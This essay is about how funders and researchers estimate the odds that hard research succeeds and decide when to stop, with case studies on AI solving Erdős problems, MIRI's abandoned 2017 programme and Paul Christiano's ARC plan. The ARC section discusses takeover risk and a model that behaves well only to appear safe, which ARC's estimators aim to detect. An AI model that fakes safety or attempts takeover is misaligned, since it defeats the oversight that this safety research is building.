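Cotton-Barratt uses the model to roughly estimate the value of further work. Suppose people spend R a year on a problem, a solution would be worth B a year, and there is a chance p of solving it by the time total effort rises from its current level z to y. An extra dollar then brings a benefit of roughly pB/(R ln(y/z)). For fusion he guessed R = $5 billion, B = $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far, which gives a benefit of about $22 per extra dollar. Raising that multiple from a hundred to ten thousand only halves the benefit, to about $11.

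Errors in the other inputs can change the estimate more than an error in the logarithm. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to anti-ageing research and mentioned that his earlier estimate had been a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable. He guessed that the work needed might be 300 times what people had already done (the natural logarithm of 300 is 5.7). Even a guess of 3 times would have improved the result only about fivefold, so most of the gap must have come from his figures for the benefit, the existing spending or the chance of success. He said that his spending figure could be ten times too high or too low.

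### What past attempts can show

A funder may prefer to start from past attempts that resemble the new one. These attempts form a *reference class*, and the share that succeeded is its *base rate*.

Drug development has some of the best records. A candidate, meaning one drug for one disease, goes through three phases of trials in people before the company applies for approval. The Biomedtracker database tracks whether candidates advance from each phase or the company drops them. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, the success rate in data for 2014 to 2023 was 47% in Phase I, 28% in Phase II and 55% in Phase III, and 92% of the candidates that companies submitted for approval reached the market. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.7% chance that a candidate starting Phase I reaches the market. For 2011 to 2020 the chance was 7.9%, and successful candidates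 took 10.5 years on average, according to an analysis of 9,704 candidates by the trade association BIO (2021).

The base rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A study reported by MIT Sloan found approval rates ranging from 3.4% for cancer to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. But CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports that the Biomedtracker analysis gave vaccines only a 9.7% chance from Phase I. Even with thousands of recorded cases, someone assessing a new vaccine could start from 10% or from 33%.

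Applying a success rate for single projects to a whole research programme is also a mistake. Suppose a programme aims to cure a disease and tests 50 candidates, each with a 6.7% chance of working. If the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.933⁵⁰, or 97%. Suppose instead that all 50 rest on one theory of the disease, which has a 20% chance of being right. If the theory is right, each candidate works about a third of the time, and if it is wrong, none do. Each candidate still has a 6.7% chance, but the programme's chance is only 20%. The records of individual candidates can't show which of these situations the programme is in.

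Drug candidates in Phase I also have a head start. Companies have already dropped many others in the laboratory, and earlier drugs have passed the trials, so we know that success is possible. A programme whose main goal nobody has reached has no such precedent.

Famous mathematical conjectures come closer to that situation. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method common in medical studies of survival. For each age, it calculates what share of the conjectures still open at that age were then resolved, so an open conjecture counts up to its present age. Averaging the times to resolution would instead leave out the open conjectures and treat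 the resolved ones as typical. The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved in any given decade, however old it is.

The constant yearly chance of success implied by the 117-year half-life seems to conflict with the unknown-difficulty model, where the chance per unit of effort falls as failures accumulate. The two can agree if effort grows. If the total work on a conjecture grew by 3% a year (an invented figure), each year would add the same fraction of a doubling, and under the Pareto version each year would have the same chance of success. An α of about 0.2 would then produce the 117-year half-life.

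Bergal acknowledges that the list of conjectures has biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually proved it, which would make conjectures look easier, or if it was especially hard, which would make them look harder. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the oldest part of the curve is based on few cases.

For research programmes, forgotten failures are probably the bigger problem. Suppose 20 out of 100 programmes reached their main goals, and historians wrote about all 20 successes but only 20 of the 80 failures. A reader who counted the cases in their books would estimate a base rate of 50%, when the true rate is 20%. Biomedtracker partly avoids this problem by recording drug candidates that companies drop, but no comparable register exists for abandoned theories.

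Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, used data up to the end of 2020 to forecast whether anyone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person, by the end of 2036. The forecast combined a base rate with updating on failure, and deliberately used only the amount of work since 1956 and the fact that it had not yet produced AGI. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years of failure, it gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 an even chance of success in their first year.

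Open Philanthropy therefore based the first-year chance on reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. A value of 1/300 gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gave a central estimate of 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%, because both were growing so fast that the years to 2036 would contain a disproportionate share of all the effort. After assigning a 10% probability to AGI being impossible and averaging over the different methods, Open Philanthropy arrived at 8%, with anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The long record of failure had little influence on this result. A forecast much below 5% would have had to rest mainly on a belief, held before the field began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Open Philanthropy meant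 the result as a starting point for people to revise with evidence about AI itself, and much more of that evidence is now available.

### Counting effort instead of years

The choice between years and effort matters most when effort is uneven. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website lists 1,217 of them. By 2026 AI systems had solved a number of these, but nobody could calculate a success rate from the announcements. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described them as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In August, OpenAI announced ten results that had each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

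*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports failures as well as successes. It describes a trial that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in September. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting, and five AI models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, a rate of 3%, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000.

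Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, allowing larger budgets and varying the setup. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
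| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, posed in 1931, was probably Erdős's oldest open problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in one attempt that took 27 hours. The model completed another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them. Someone who had ranked the problems by age, assuming that older ones are harder, would have put problem 1 among the least promising.

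The $405 is closer to the cost of the work that remained for GPT-6 Astra than to the whole difficulty of problem 1. Difficulty includes all the effort spent towards a solution, and GPT-6 Astra had learned from centuries of human mathematics, including work on this problem. Nobody has a good estimate of that earlier human effort.

A problem may also stay open because few people try it. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the nine as unambiguous solutions to whole problems. Bloom says that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until his website revived them. Some were not really open,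 and Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes most of AI's help with Erdős problems as a souped-up literature search. The time a problem has stayed open is therefore strong evidence of difficulty only if specialists worked on it steadily.

The repeated attempts also show that Cotton-Barratt's assumption of a single fixed difficulty for each problem is not strictly true. The cost of solving problem 74 varied almost sixfold between attempts, and two of the attempts on problem 1 failed altogether. One failure at a given budget therefore doesn't prove that the problem needs a larger one. But the assumption seems good enough for rough estimates, because a sixfold spread is less than one order of magnitude, while the uncertainty about a new problem may cover three or four.

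Spending more produced more solutions, but with diminishing returns. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run, and raised the number of solutions from two to five. This fits a model in which each doubling of effort has a similar chance of success. However, five solutions are too few to test the model properly, and some of the money was spent on solving the same problems again.

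Two of the five conjectures were false, so proving them was impossible, but the trial also counted a disproof as success. The value of q therefore depends on how people word the goal. If the goal is to settle a conjecture either way, q is close to zero, because the goal is impossible only if the usual axioms can neither prove nor refute the conjecture. In another Epoch collection, solvers must produce an object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that may not exist, and an estimated 10–40% of the problems are unsolvable.

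The 3% success rate soon went out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from over 700 papers that OpenAI had released that month, produced by a model not yet available to the public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved 372 of them, using on average about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by its public models. That would be a success rate of 9%, but OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve, and only 127 of the solutions came with computer-checked proofs.

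A better tool changes how much a unit of effort achieves, so a funder has to convert old and new effort into the same unit. In the worked example, 1,000 researcher-years had failed and another 1,000 had a 17% chance of success. If a new tool makes each researcher ten times as productive, 900 researcher-years would cover the remaining work up to the limit of 10,000, with a 57% chance of success. The tool doesn't change the chance that the goal is possible, but it reduces the effort needed to search up to that limit from 9,000 researcher-years to 900. This assumes that the tool speeds up all of the work. If it only makes proofs faster to check, and the programme is waiting for an idea, the old estimate still applies.

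## What to test first and when to stop

Researchers who have estimated their chances still have to decide which part of the work to do first and how long to continue without results. These decisions are connected because a team that tests the weakest part of its plan early can stop early if that part fails.

### The order of tasks

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used to begin his projects with the easy parts, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan, including the work he had finished. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time.

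A quick test of an untried idea should come before a long calculation of a familiar kind, because the calculation will almost certainly work. This isn't quite the same as doing the hardest task first, because people call a task hard when it takes a long time as well as when it is likely to fail.

In this invented example, a project succeeds only if both of its steps succeed. Step A takes one month and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B takes three months and succeeds 40% of the time. The team stops as soon as a step fails.

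- **Starting with B:** the team always spends three months on B, and goes on to A 40% of the time. The expected time is 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 months.
- **Starting with A:** the expected time is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 months.

The project has a 36% chance of success in either order. The order only changes how much time the team loses when the project fails.

Steinhardt's first measure of information is the *expected time saved*. If the team starts with B and B fails, it saves the month that A would have taken, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 months. If it starts with A, the expected saving is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 months. Steinhardt thought this measure was impractical for more than a few tasks, because ten tasks have over 3.6 million possible orders. But swapping two neighbouring tasks doesn't change the expected time spent on any of the others, so the team only has to compare neighbours. If p is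 a task's chance of success and T is the time it takes, the best order runs from the highest value of (1 − p)/T to the lowest. That value is 0.2 per month for B and 0.1 for A, so B comes first.

This calculation assumes that the team discovers a failure only at the end of a task. Steinhardt's second measure, the *failure rate*, assumes instead that a failure is equally likely to appear at any moment of work. The rate is ln(1/p)/T, or about 0.31 a month for B and 0.11 for A, so B should still go first. The expected times fall to about 2.3 months starting with B and 2.7 starting with A, because the team can discover a failure before finishing a task.

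The two measures can rank tasks differently. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, the easy task should go first. If they can appear at any time, the hard task should go first, because it would probably fail well before four hours had passed. But the wrong order adds at most six minutes on average, so a difference like this hardly matters.

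A team can save a lot of time by checking whether a task is feasible before doing it. Steinhardt calls this *de-risking*. Someone who needs a large dataset can download a few thousand examples and read some of them before processing the rest. Someone building a system with a difficult component can first use a fake one that has access to the right answers. If the system performs badly even then, there is no reason to build the real component. A mathematician can look for a counterexample before attempting a proof.

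Steinhardt estimates that sorting tasks by failure rate makes research two to three times as efficient, and that de-risking helps considerably more. His evidence is his own experience. He made little progress for over a year before working this way, then completed a project every four months on average, but he had also changed other habits.

The arithmetic also assumes that the steps can go in any order and that one failure ends the project. In practice a failure often rules out only one version of a step. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the possible versions of an approach. He once spent months on different approaches before realizing that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the first couple of weeks of data. Asking why something failed is therefore useful, as when physicists calculated how far Weber's bars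 fell short.

### A constant-rate stopping rule

Sometimes no quick test can show whether an approach is sound, and the only evidence is that it hasn't worked yet. The simplest model of this situation assumes that a sound approach succeeds at a constant rate λ per year, and that an unsound one never succeeds. (In the unknown-difficulty model above, the rate fell as failures accumulated.)

Let p₀ be the probability at the start that the approach is sound. A sound approach goes t years without success with probability e^(−λt), and an unsound one always does. After t years without success, the probability that the approach is sound is therefore:

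p = p₀e^(−λt) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−λt))

If success is worth V and the work costs c a year, one more year brings an expected benefit of about pλV. The funder should continue while pλV is greater than c, and stop when p falls to c/(λV).

Suppose λ = 0.1, V = 100, c = 2 and p₀ = 0.5. At first, a year of work has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 and costs 2. The expected benefit falls to 2, the same as the cost, when p reaches 0.2, after ln 4/0.1, or about 14 years.

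This rule abandons the 25% of sound approaches that have not succeeded after 14 years. The funder should accept that loss because an approach that has failed for that long is four times as likely to be unsound as sound, and continuing to pay for all the unsound ones would cost more than the remaining successes are worth.

The stopping time depends on all four inputs.

| Change to the example | Probability at which work stops | Years without success before stopping |
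|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14 |
| Success is worth 200 | 10% | 22 |
| The work costs 4 a year | 40% | 4 |
| The approach starts with an 80% chance of being sound | 20% | 28 |
| A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 0.05 a year | 40% | 8 |
| A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year | 10% | 11 |

The funder should stop sooner if the success rate of sound approaches is either halved or doubled. Halving it makes each year of work worth less, while doubling it makes each year of failure stronger evidence that this approach is unsound.

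The exact stopping date matters less than the table might suggest. With the original numbers, the whole programme's expected value after costs is 16.1 if the funder is prepared to wait 14 years, 15.3 if the limit is 10 years, and 14.6 if it is 20. Waiting 30 years halves the expected value, and a funder who never stops an unsound programme will keep paying for it indefinitely.

It makes sense to choose a limit in advance, because all the inputs are rough guesses and someone who wants to continue in year 14 can always find a reason to change them. Deciding that success would be worth twice as much, for example, would allow eight more years of work.

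### Several teams, several stages, several approaches

Economists call such choices *bandit problems*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses a version with several players. Each player divides effort between a safe option with a known return and a risky one. The risky option is either good for everyone and pays out at random times, or bad for everyone and never pays out. The players can see one another's results, like oil companies drilling in the same new field.

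Suppose the safe option returns 1 a year, a good risky option averages 2 a year in payouts that come once a decade, and players discount the future at 5% a year. A player who considered only this year's return would give up on the risky option when the chance that it was good fell below 50%. By the formula in Keller and colleagues, a single player should continue until the chance falls to 25%, because the first payout would prove that the option is good and the player could then use it permanently. The V in the funder's rule should therefore include everything that success makes possible later.

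Five players who cooperate should continue until the chance falls to about 8%, because all five benefit from a discovery. But if each acts only in its own interest and they all behave alike, they give up at 25%, just as a single player would, because each would rather let the others pay for the research. Separate funders of the same programme may therefore all withdraw too early, even if each decides sensibly.

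A funder can also divide the decision into stages. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, pointed out that a funder deciding whether to fund a project now should take into account that it can review the project later. Suppose a preliminary study costs 5 and has a 30% chance of showing that an approach works. Developing the approach would then cost 40 and produce a result worth 100. A funder who must commit to both stages at the start should refuse, because 0.3 × 100 − 45 = −15. A funder who can stop after the study should pay for it, because 0.3 × (100 − 40) − 5 = 13, even though the project will probably end there. The order of the stages affects whether the project is worth starting, because this advantage would disappear if the expensive stage had to come first.

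*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can pay to think of new approaches at any time. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. Valid approaches take longer to succeed if the problem is hard. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed time, then move on to the next and never go back.

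A solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is should sometimes return to an abandoned approach. Suppose each approach has an even chance of being valid, and the problem has an even chance of being hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After a fruitless year on the first approach, the chance that it is valid falls from 50% to 31%. After a fruitless year on a second approach, the chance that the first is valid rises to 35%. The second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, in which case the first approach would probably have failed within a year even if it were valid. Wu shows that the solver should alternate between trying a new approach and dividing effort among all the approaches found so far.

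In Wu's model, the solver never stops looking for new approaches unless the hard version of the problem is impossible, in which case it eventually stops. But the model includes only the effort of thinking of approaches, not the effort of working on them, so a funder who has to pay salaries can't conclude from it that the search should never stop.

### Sunk costs

After 14 years, the funder in the example has spent 28. This is a *sunk cost*, meaning that the funder can't recover it. It doesn't appear in the stopping rule, which compares only the next year's cost with the next year's expected benefit.

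Suppose a different project has cost 90 so far and, if finished, is now certain to produce a result worth 20. If finishing it will cost another 5, the funder should finish it, even though the whole project will have lost 75. If finishing it will cost another 25, the funder should stop. People often continue in the second case to avoid having wasted the 90, and some would cancel the project in the first case out of anger.

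Past work still matters, partly because a long period without results is evidence about whether the approach is sound. Past spending may also have left trained people and working equipment, which make the next year cheaper or more productive. That was the sensible part of Peirce's advice on established projects.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The constant-rate model takes into account only whether a programme has succeeded. But most programmes also produce intermediate results, and Imre Lakatos proposed a test that uses them.

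In Lakatos's 1970 account, a research programme has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members refuse to give up. When an observation conflicts with the programme, they change other assumptions to protect the core. A programme is *progressive* if these changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away facts that were already known. Newton's theory of gravity was progressive, for example, because astronomers used it to predict the return of Halley's comet, which reappeared in 1758.

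Paul Feyerabend objected in the same year that the test has no practical force without a time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so its members can always say they are waiting for that to happen. Any particular limit would be arbitrary, because if they may wait ten years, they could just as reasonably wait eleven.

A degenerating research programme can recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that all atoms are made of hydrogen, which would make every atomic weight a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many chemists considered the idea refuted when chlorine turned out to weigh about 35.5 times as much as hydrogen. About a century later, chemists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37 times as much. Lakatos used this case himself, but he accepted staying with a degenerating programme only if its members admitted how badly it was doing and kept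 a public record of its successes and failures. He also thought that journals and funders could rightly turn such a programme away.

Feyerabend was right that Lakatos's test can't determine when to stop. The stopping rule can, because it includes what is lost by waiting and the value of success, which neither philosopher had put into the test. Prout's idea could have recovered after any length of time, but that wouldn't have justified paying a laboratory to work on it for a hundred years.

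Lakatos's test is more useful as a source of evidence for the stopping rule. Suppose researchers in a programme predict one specific intermediate result each year, and the prediction succeeds 60% of the time if the programme is sound and 20% if it is unsound. If the programme started with an even chance of being sound, three missed predictions in a row reduce that chance to 11% (odds of (0.4/0.8)³, or one to eight). In the constant-rate example, three years without success reduced it only to 43%. A funder with good intermediate predictions could therefore stop after three years instead of fourteen.

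Members of the programme have to write their predictions down beforehand, and an unsound programme must be unlikely to fulfil them. A prediction that chess programs' ratings would rise would have failed the second condition as evidence about human thought, because programs that played nothing like people fulfilled it every year.

### MIRI's research directions of 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, started a new alignment programme in 2017 and dropped it as its main effort in 2020. Its earlier agenda from 2014, *Agent Foundations*, was mostly mathematical and dealt with questions such as how a system can reason about a world it is part of.

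The 2017 directions involved much more software. AI developers train most current systems by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to improve its outputs. The result may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) described a search for an alternative that would be just as widely applicable but transparent from the start. MIRI wanted "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about alignment without constantly talking nonsense by accident. It didn't expect to compete with ordinary AI systems at tasks such as recognizing cats.

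In November 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, and some hoped it would solve all the basic alignment problems. Lakatos might have appreciated at least one sign of progress. While working mainly on the new directions, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, came across a solution to the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda.

Outsiders couldn't check much of this because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private by default. It worried that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and its researchers said they thought more freely in private. The disadvantages MIRI listed included less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty for donors in judging its work. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), published by MIRI, mentioned that some donors felt they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give.

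In December 2019 Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He said he felt less confused each week and expected exciting results "reasonably soon" (MIRI, 2019). MIRI had added eight research staff in two years and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began looking for something new (MIRI, 2020). Work related to Agent Foundations continued, and MIRI kept its main goal. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a search for approaches more likely to solve alignment.

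### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI's two main signals were that it had made less concrete progress than it expected, and that the work was moving too slowly for the time Soares thought was left before someone built AGI. He still had some hope for the theory and didn't claim to have found a flaw in it. He also had no better approach to switch to, since he remained pessimistic about most other groups' proposals.

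The stopping rule can explain this. If success is worth 100 and a year of work costs 2, an approach that is certainly sound but has a success rate of 0.02 a year would barely cover its cost. Researchers can therefore have good reason to leave an approach because it is slow, even if they think the underlying idea is sound. The cost c should also include the value of what the staff could be doing instead. MIRI made this point when it said that rescue efforts took time from the search for better plans.

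The feeling of becoming less confused turned out to be a poor signal, or at least no substitute for results. The feeling was still encouraging in December 2019, when MIRI was planning to expand. Results would have been a better signal if MIRI had said publicly which ones it expected and by when. MIRI named no result or date that would end the programme in its 2018 and 2019 announcements, whereas the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, later used a 6–12 month test.

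Soares didn't know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the theory was wrong. The solver in Wu's model faces the same ambiguity, but without poor execution as a possibility. MIRI kept a few people on the old directions while others explored new ones, which looks rather like Wu's best plan and makes sense when nobody knows which explanation is right.

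Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI should have stopped sooner. Hiring eight people before there was a major result looks like the mistake Steinhardt warned about, building before testing the riskiest part. But MIRI thought that good engineers would speed up the research itself, so the hires may have been a way to get an answer faster. Deciding between these readings would require knowing what the researchers tried, in what order, and what they expected each time, which the public record Lakatos called for would have included.

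### The turn to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan and didn't find one in technical research. Meanwhile, it grew more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. It also became somewhat more hopeful about governments, partly because policymakers and the public took warnings about AI more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) described the new priority as public communication and policy change. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time, and it started a team to research the technical side of regulation. Its leaders thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other they knew of.

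In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. MIRI called this "parting ways", but Abram Demski, who lost his job, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. MIRI still did some alignment research, but much less than before, according to a member of its communications staff who answered a question from Roko (2024) in December 2024.

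One reader of the June announcement raised a good objection. Halting AI development is meant to gain time for something, and alignment research is an obvious candidate. If governments agreed to a halt, research that had been too slow for the old deadline might become worth doing again. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation was open to funding work that would be useful only after a halt, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it. The employee was still glad that the research existed.

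This reply suggests that the deadline was only part of the reason. If the leaders had thought the work was sound but slow, a plan to gain decades should have made it more attractive. They may have doubted the approach itself, or thought a halt so unlikely that it hardly affected their decision. MIRI's announcement doesn't make clear which, and another reader asked for a postmortem.

A third reader drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The reader concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their own agenda without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work.

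## Accepting a small chance of a large result

MIRI's leaders stopped supporting Agent Foundations because they no longer had enough hope in it. Paul Christiano made nearly the opposite choice in 2026. He returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded, and to work on a plan that he gave about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals. He had other options, since he had co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible and had led safety at the US government's main AI agency. He defended his choice with an expected-value argument.

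### The four premises

An argument of this kind for a goal that will probably fail needs four premises:

1. Reaching the goal would bring a very large benefit.
2. There is a real chance of reaching it.
3. This particular work adds to that chance.
4. The people involved couldn't do more good elsewhere.

The third premise is easy to forget. If a goal has a 6% chance of being reached without a team and a 10% chance with it, the team adds only 4 percentage points.

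In AI safety the benefit is often a reduction in *takeover risk*, the probability that AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power. Let r be that risk, f the fraction of it that success would remove, and Δp the amount that the work adds to the chance of success. The work then reduces the risk by roughly:

r × f × Δp

By the fourth premise, this has to be more than the same people would achieve in their best alternative job.

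### ARC's plan

Developers learn how a neural network behaves mostly by running it on examples. If a model would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million tests will probably miss it. ARC wants to work out the behaviour from the network's internal computation instead.

In a simple example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold together. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this with random tests would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions separately with about three million runs. The structure of real networks is far too complicated for people to follow, so ARC wants explanations that a computer can find and use. Such an explanation might be as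 large as the network itself.

ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it comes from reasoning about structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. Suppose a program outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs, although a rough analysis of its structure suggested an average of 0. Someone relying on samples would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would count the hundred 1s but keep assuming an average of 0 for all other inputs until it had an explanation for the 1s. This caution is useful, even if it looks stubborn, because a model behaving well only to appear safe would produce the same reassuring results.

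ARC plans to watch a network during training, record structure as it forms, and pass this record to an estimator as "advice". The estimator would calculate the probability of catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that probability. Inspecting the finished network alone might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a programmer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from the code than from its outputs, and a network might be just as unreadable.

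Christiano used chess to explain how the estimator would be used. It would never report that a chess program isn't trying to win, but it would give a lower chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying. Similarly, if a model began a takeover attempt, the estimator would give a higher chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong.

The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every surprising pattern in a computation has a good explanation, even if nobody can prove that the pattern holds. For example, mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Nobody has proved this, but a short argument supports it. Primes thin out slowly, and if they are otherwise scattered more or less at random, such pairs should keep turning up. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely right.

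The second bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the pattern. Mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the patterns they found by hand. Christiano hopes that gradient descent, which finds the much more complicated patterns inside neural networks, can also find explanations for them. He puts the chance that this bet is right below 50%.

### Christiano's estimate

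The 10% estimate is the chance that ARC succeeds before AI systems make its researchers obsolete, so it already accounts for the risk of finishing too late. In October 2026 Christiano still put ARC's chance closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He thought success would cut takeover risk "by a lot". He also thought ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk by a couple of per cent of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

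That is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. Christiano didn't show how he reached this figure. If success halved the risk, it would remove 10 points, so ARC's work would have to add 4 points to the chance of success (10 × 0.04 = 0.4). If success removed only a fifth of the risk, or 4 points, the whole 10% chance of success would have to be due to ARC. Both calculations leave out some smaller benefits that he also counted.

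Success might not halve the risk. ARC's methods are a backup in case the existing ones all break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that they will. He also thinks it fairly likely that the existing methods could work but developers will apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. He called this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. One reader added that compact explanations of how AI systems think could help people build more capable ones, and any harm from that would have to be subtracted from the benefit.

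| Takeover risk | Fraction removed by success | Points ARC adds to the chance of success | Reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1/2 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 1/5 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 20% | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 1/2 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1/2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1/2 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 1/5 | 1 | 0.01 |

A risk of 50% is plausible. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano says takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast as they could. But if the risk in this calculation goes up, the other inputs should change too. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that without a slowdown Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. A race like that makes ARC's result more valuable but leaves less time to get it.

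Christiano supports the fourth premise by saying that very few other options compete with ARC, but he doesn't estimate how much those options would reduce the risk. If the same people could reduce it by 0.1 points in other safety work, ARC would be four times as good. If they could reduce it by 0.5 points, they should do the other work, even if Christiano is right about everything else. He also points out that if every safety project with similar resources were this promising, some of the gambles would pay off. If each project removed 2% of the remaining risk, about 35 of them would halve it.

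The chance to stop early raises the expected value of trying a plan that may fail. Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that ARC's plan takes four years and has an expected benefit of 0.4 points of risk reduction, and that its staff could otherwise reduce the risk by 0.1 points a year. Both options are then worth 0.4 points, so there is no reason to prefer the plan. But if there is an even chance that failure becomes clear after one year, the staff could then spend the other three years on work worth 0.3 points, which adds 0.15 to the expected value of trying ARC's plan first.

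Taking a small chance on a large result works only if ARC can recognize failure. Christiano said that ARC would give up on a method that didn't scale as well as the training process. He also said that explaining AlgZoo, a set of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone that ARC couldn't yet reach. These are more definite tests than MIRI announced in 2018 and 2019, though Christiano didn't set a separate date for either.

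### Results on random networks

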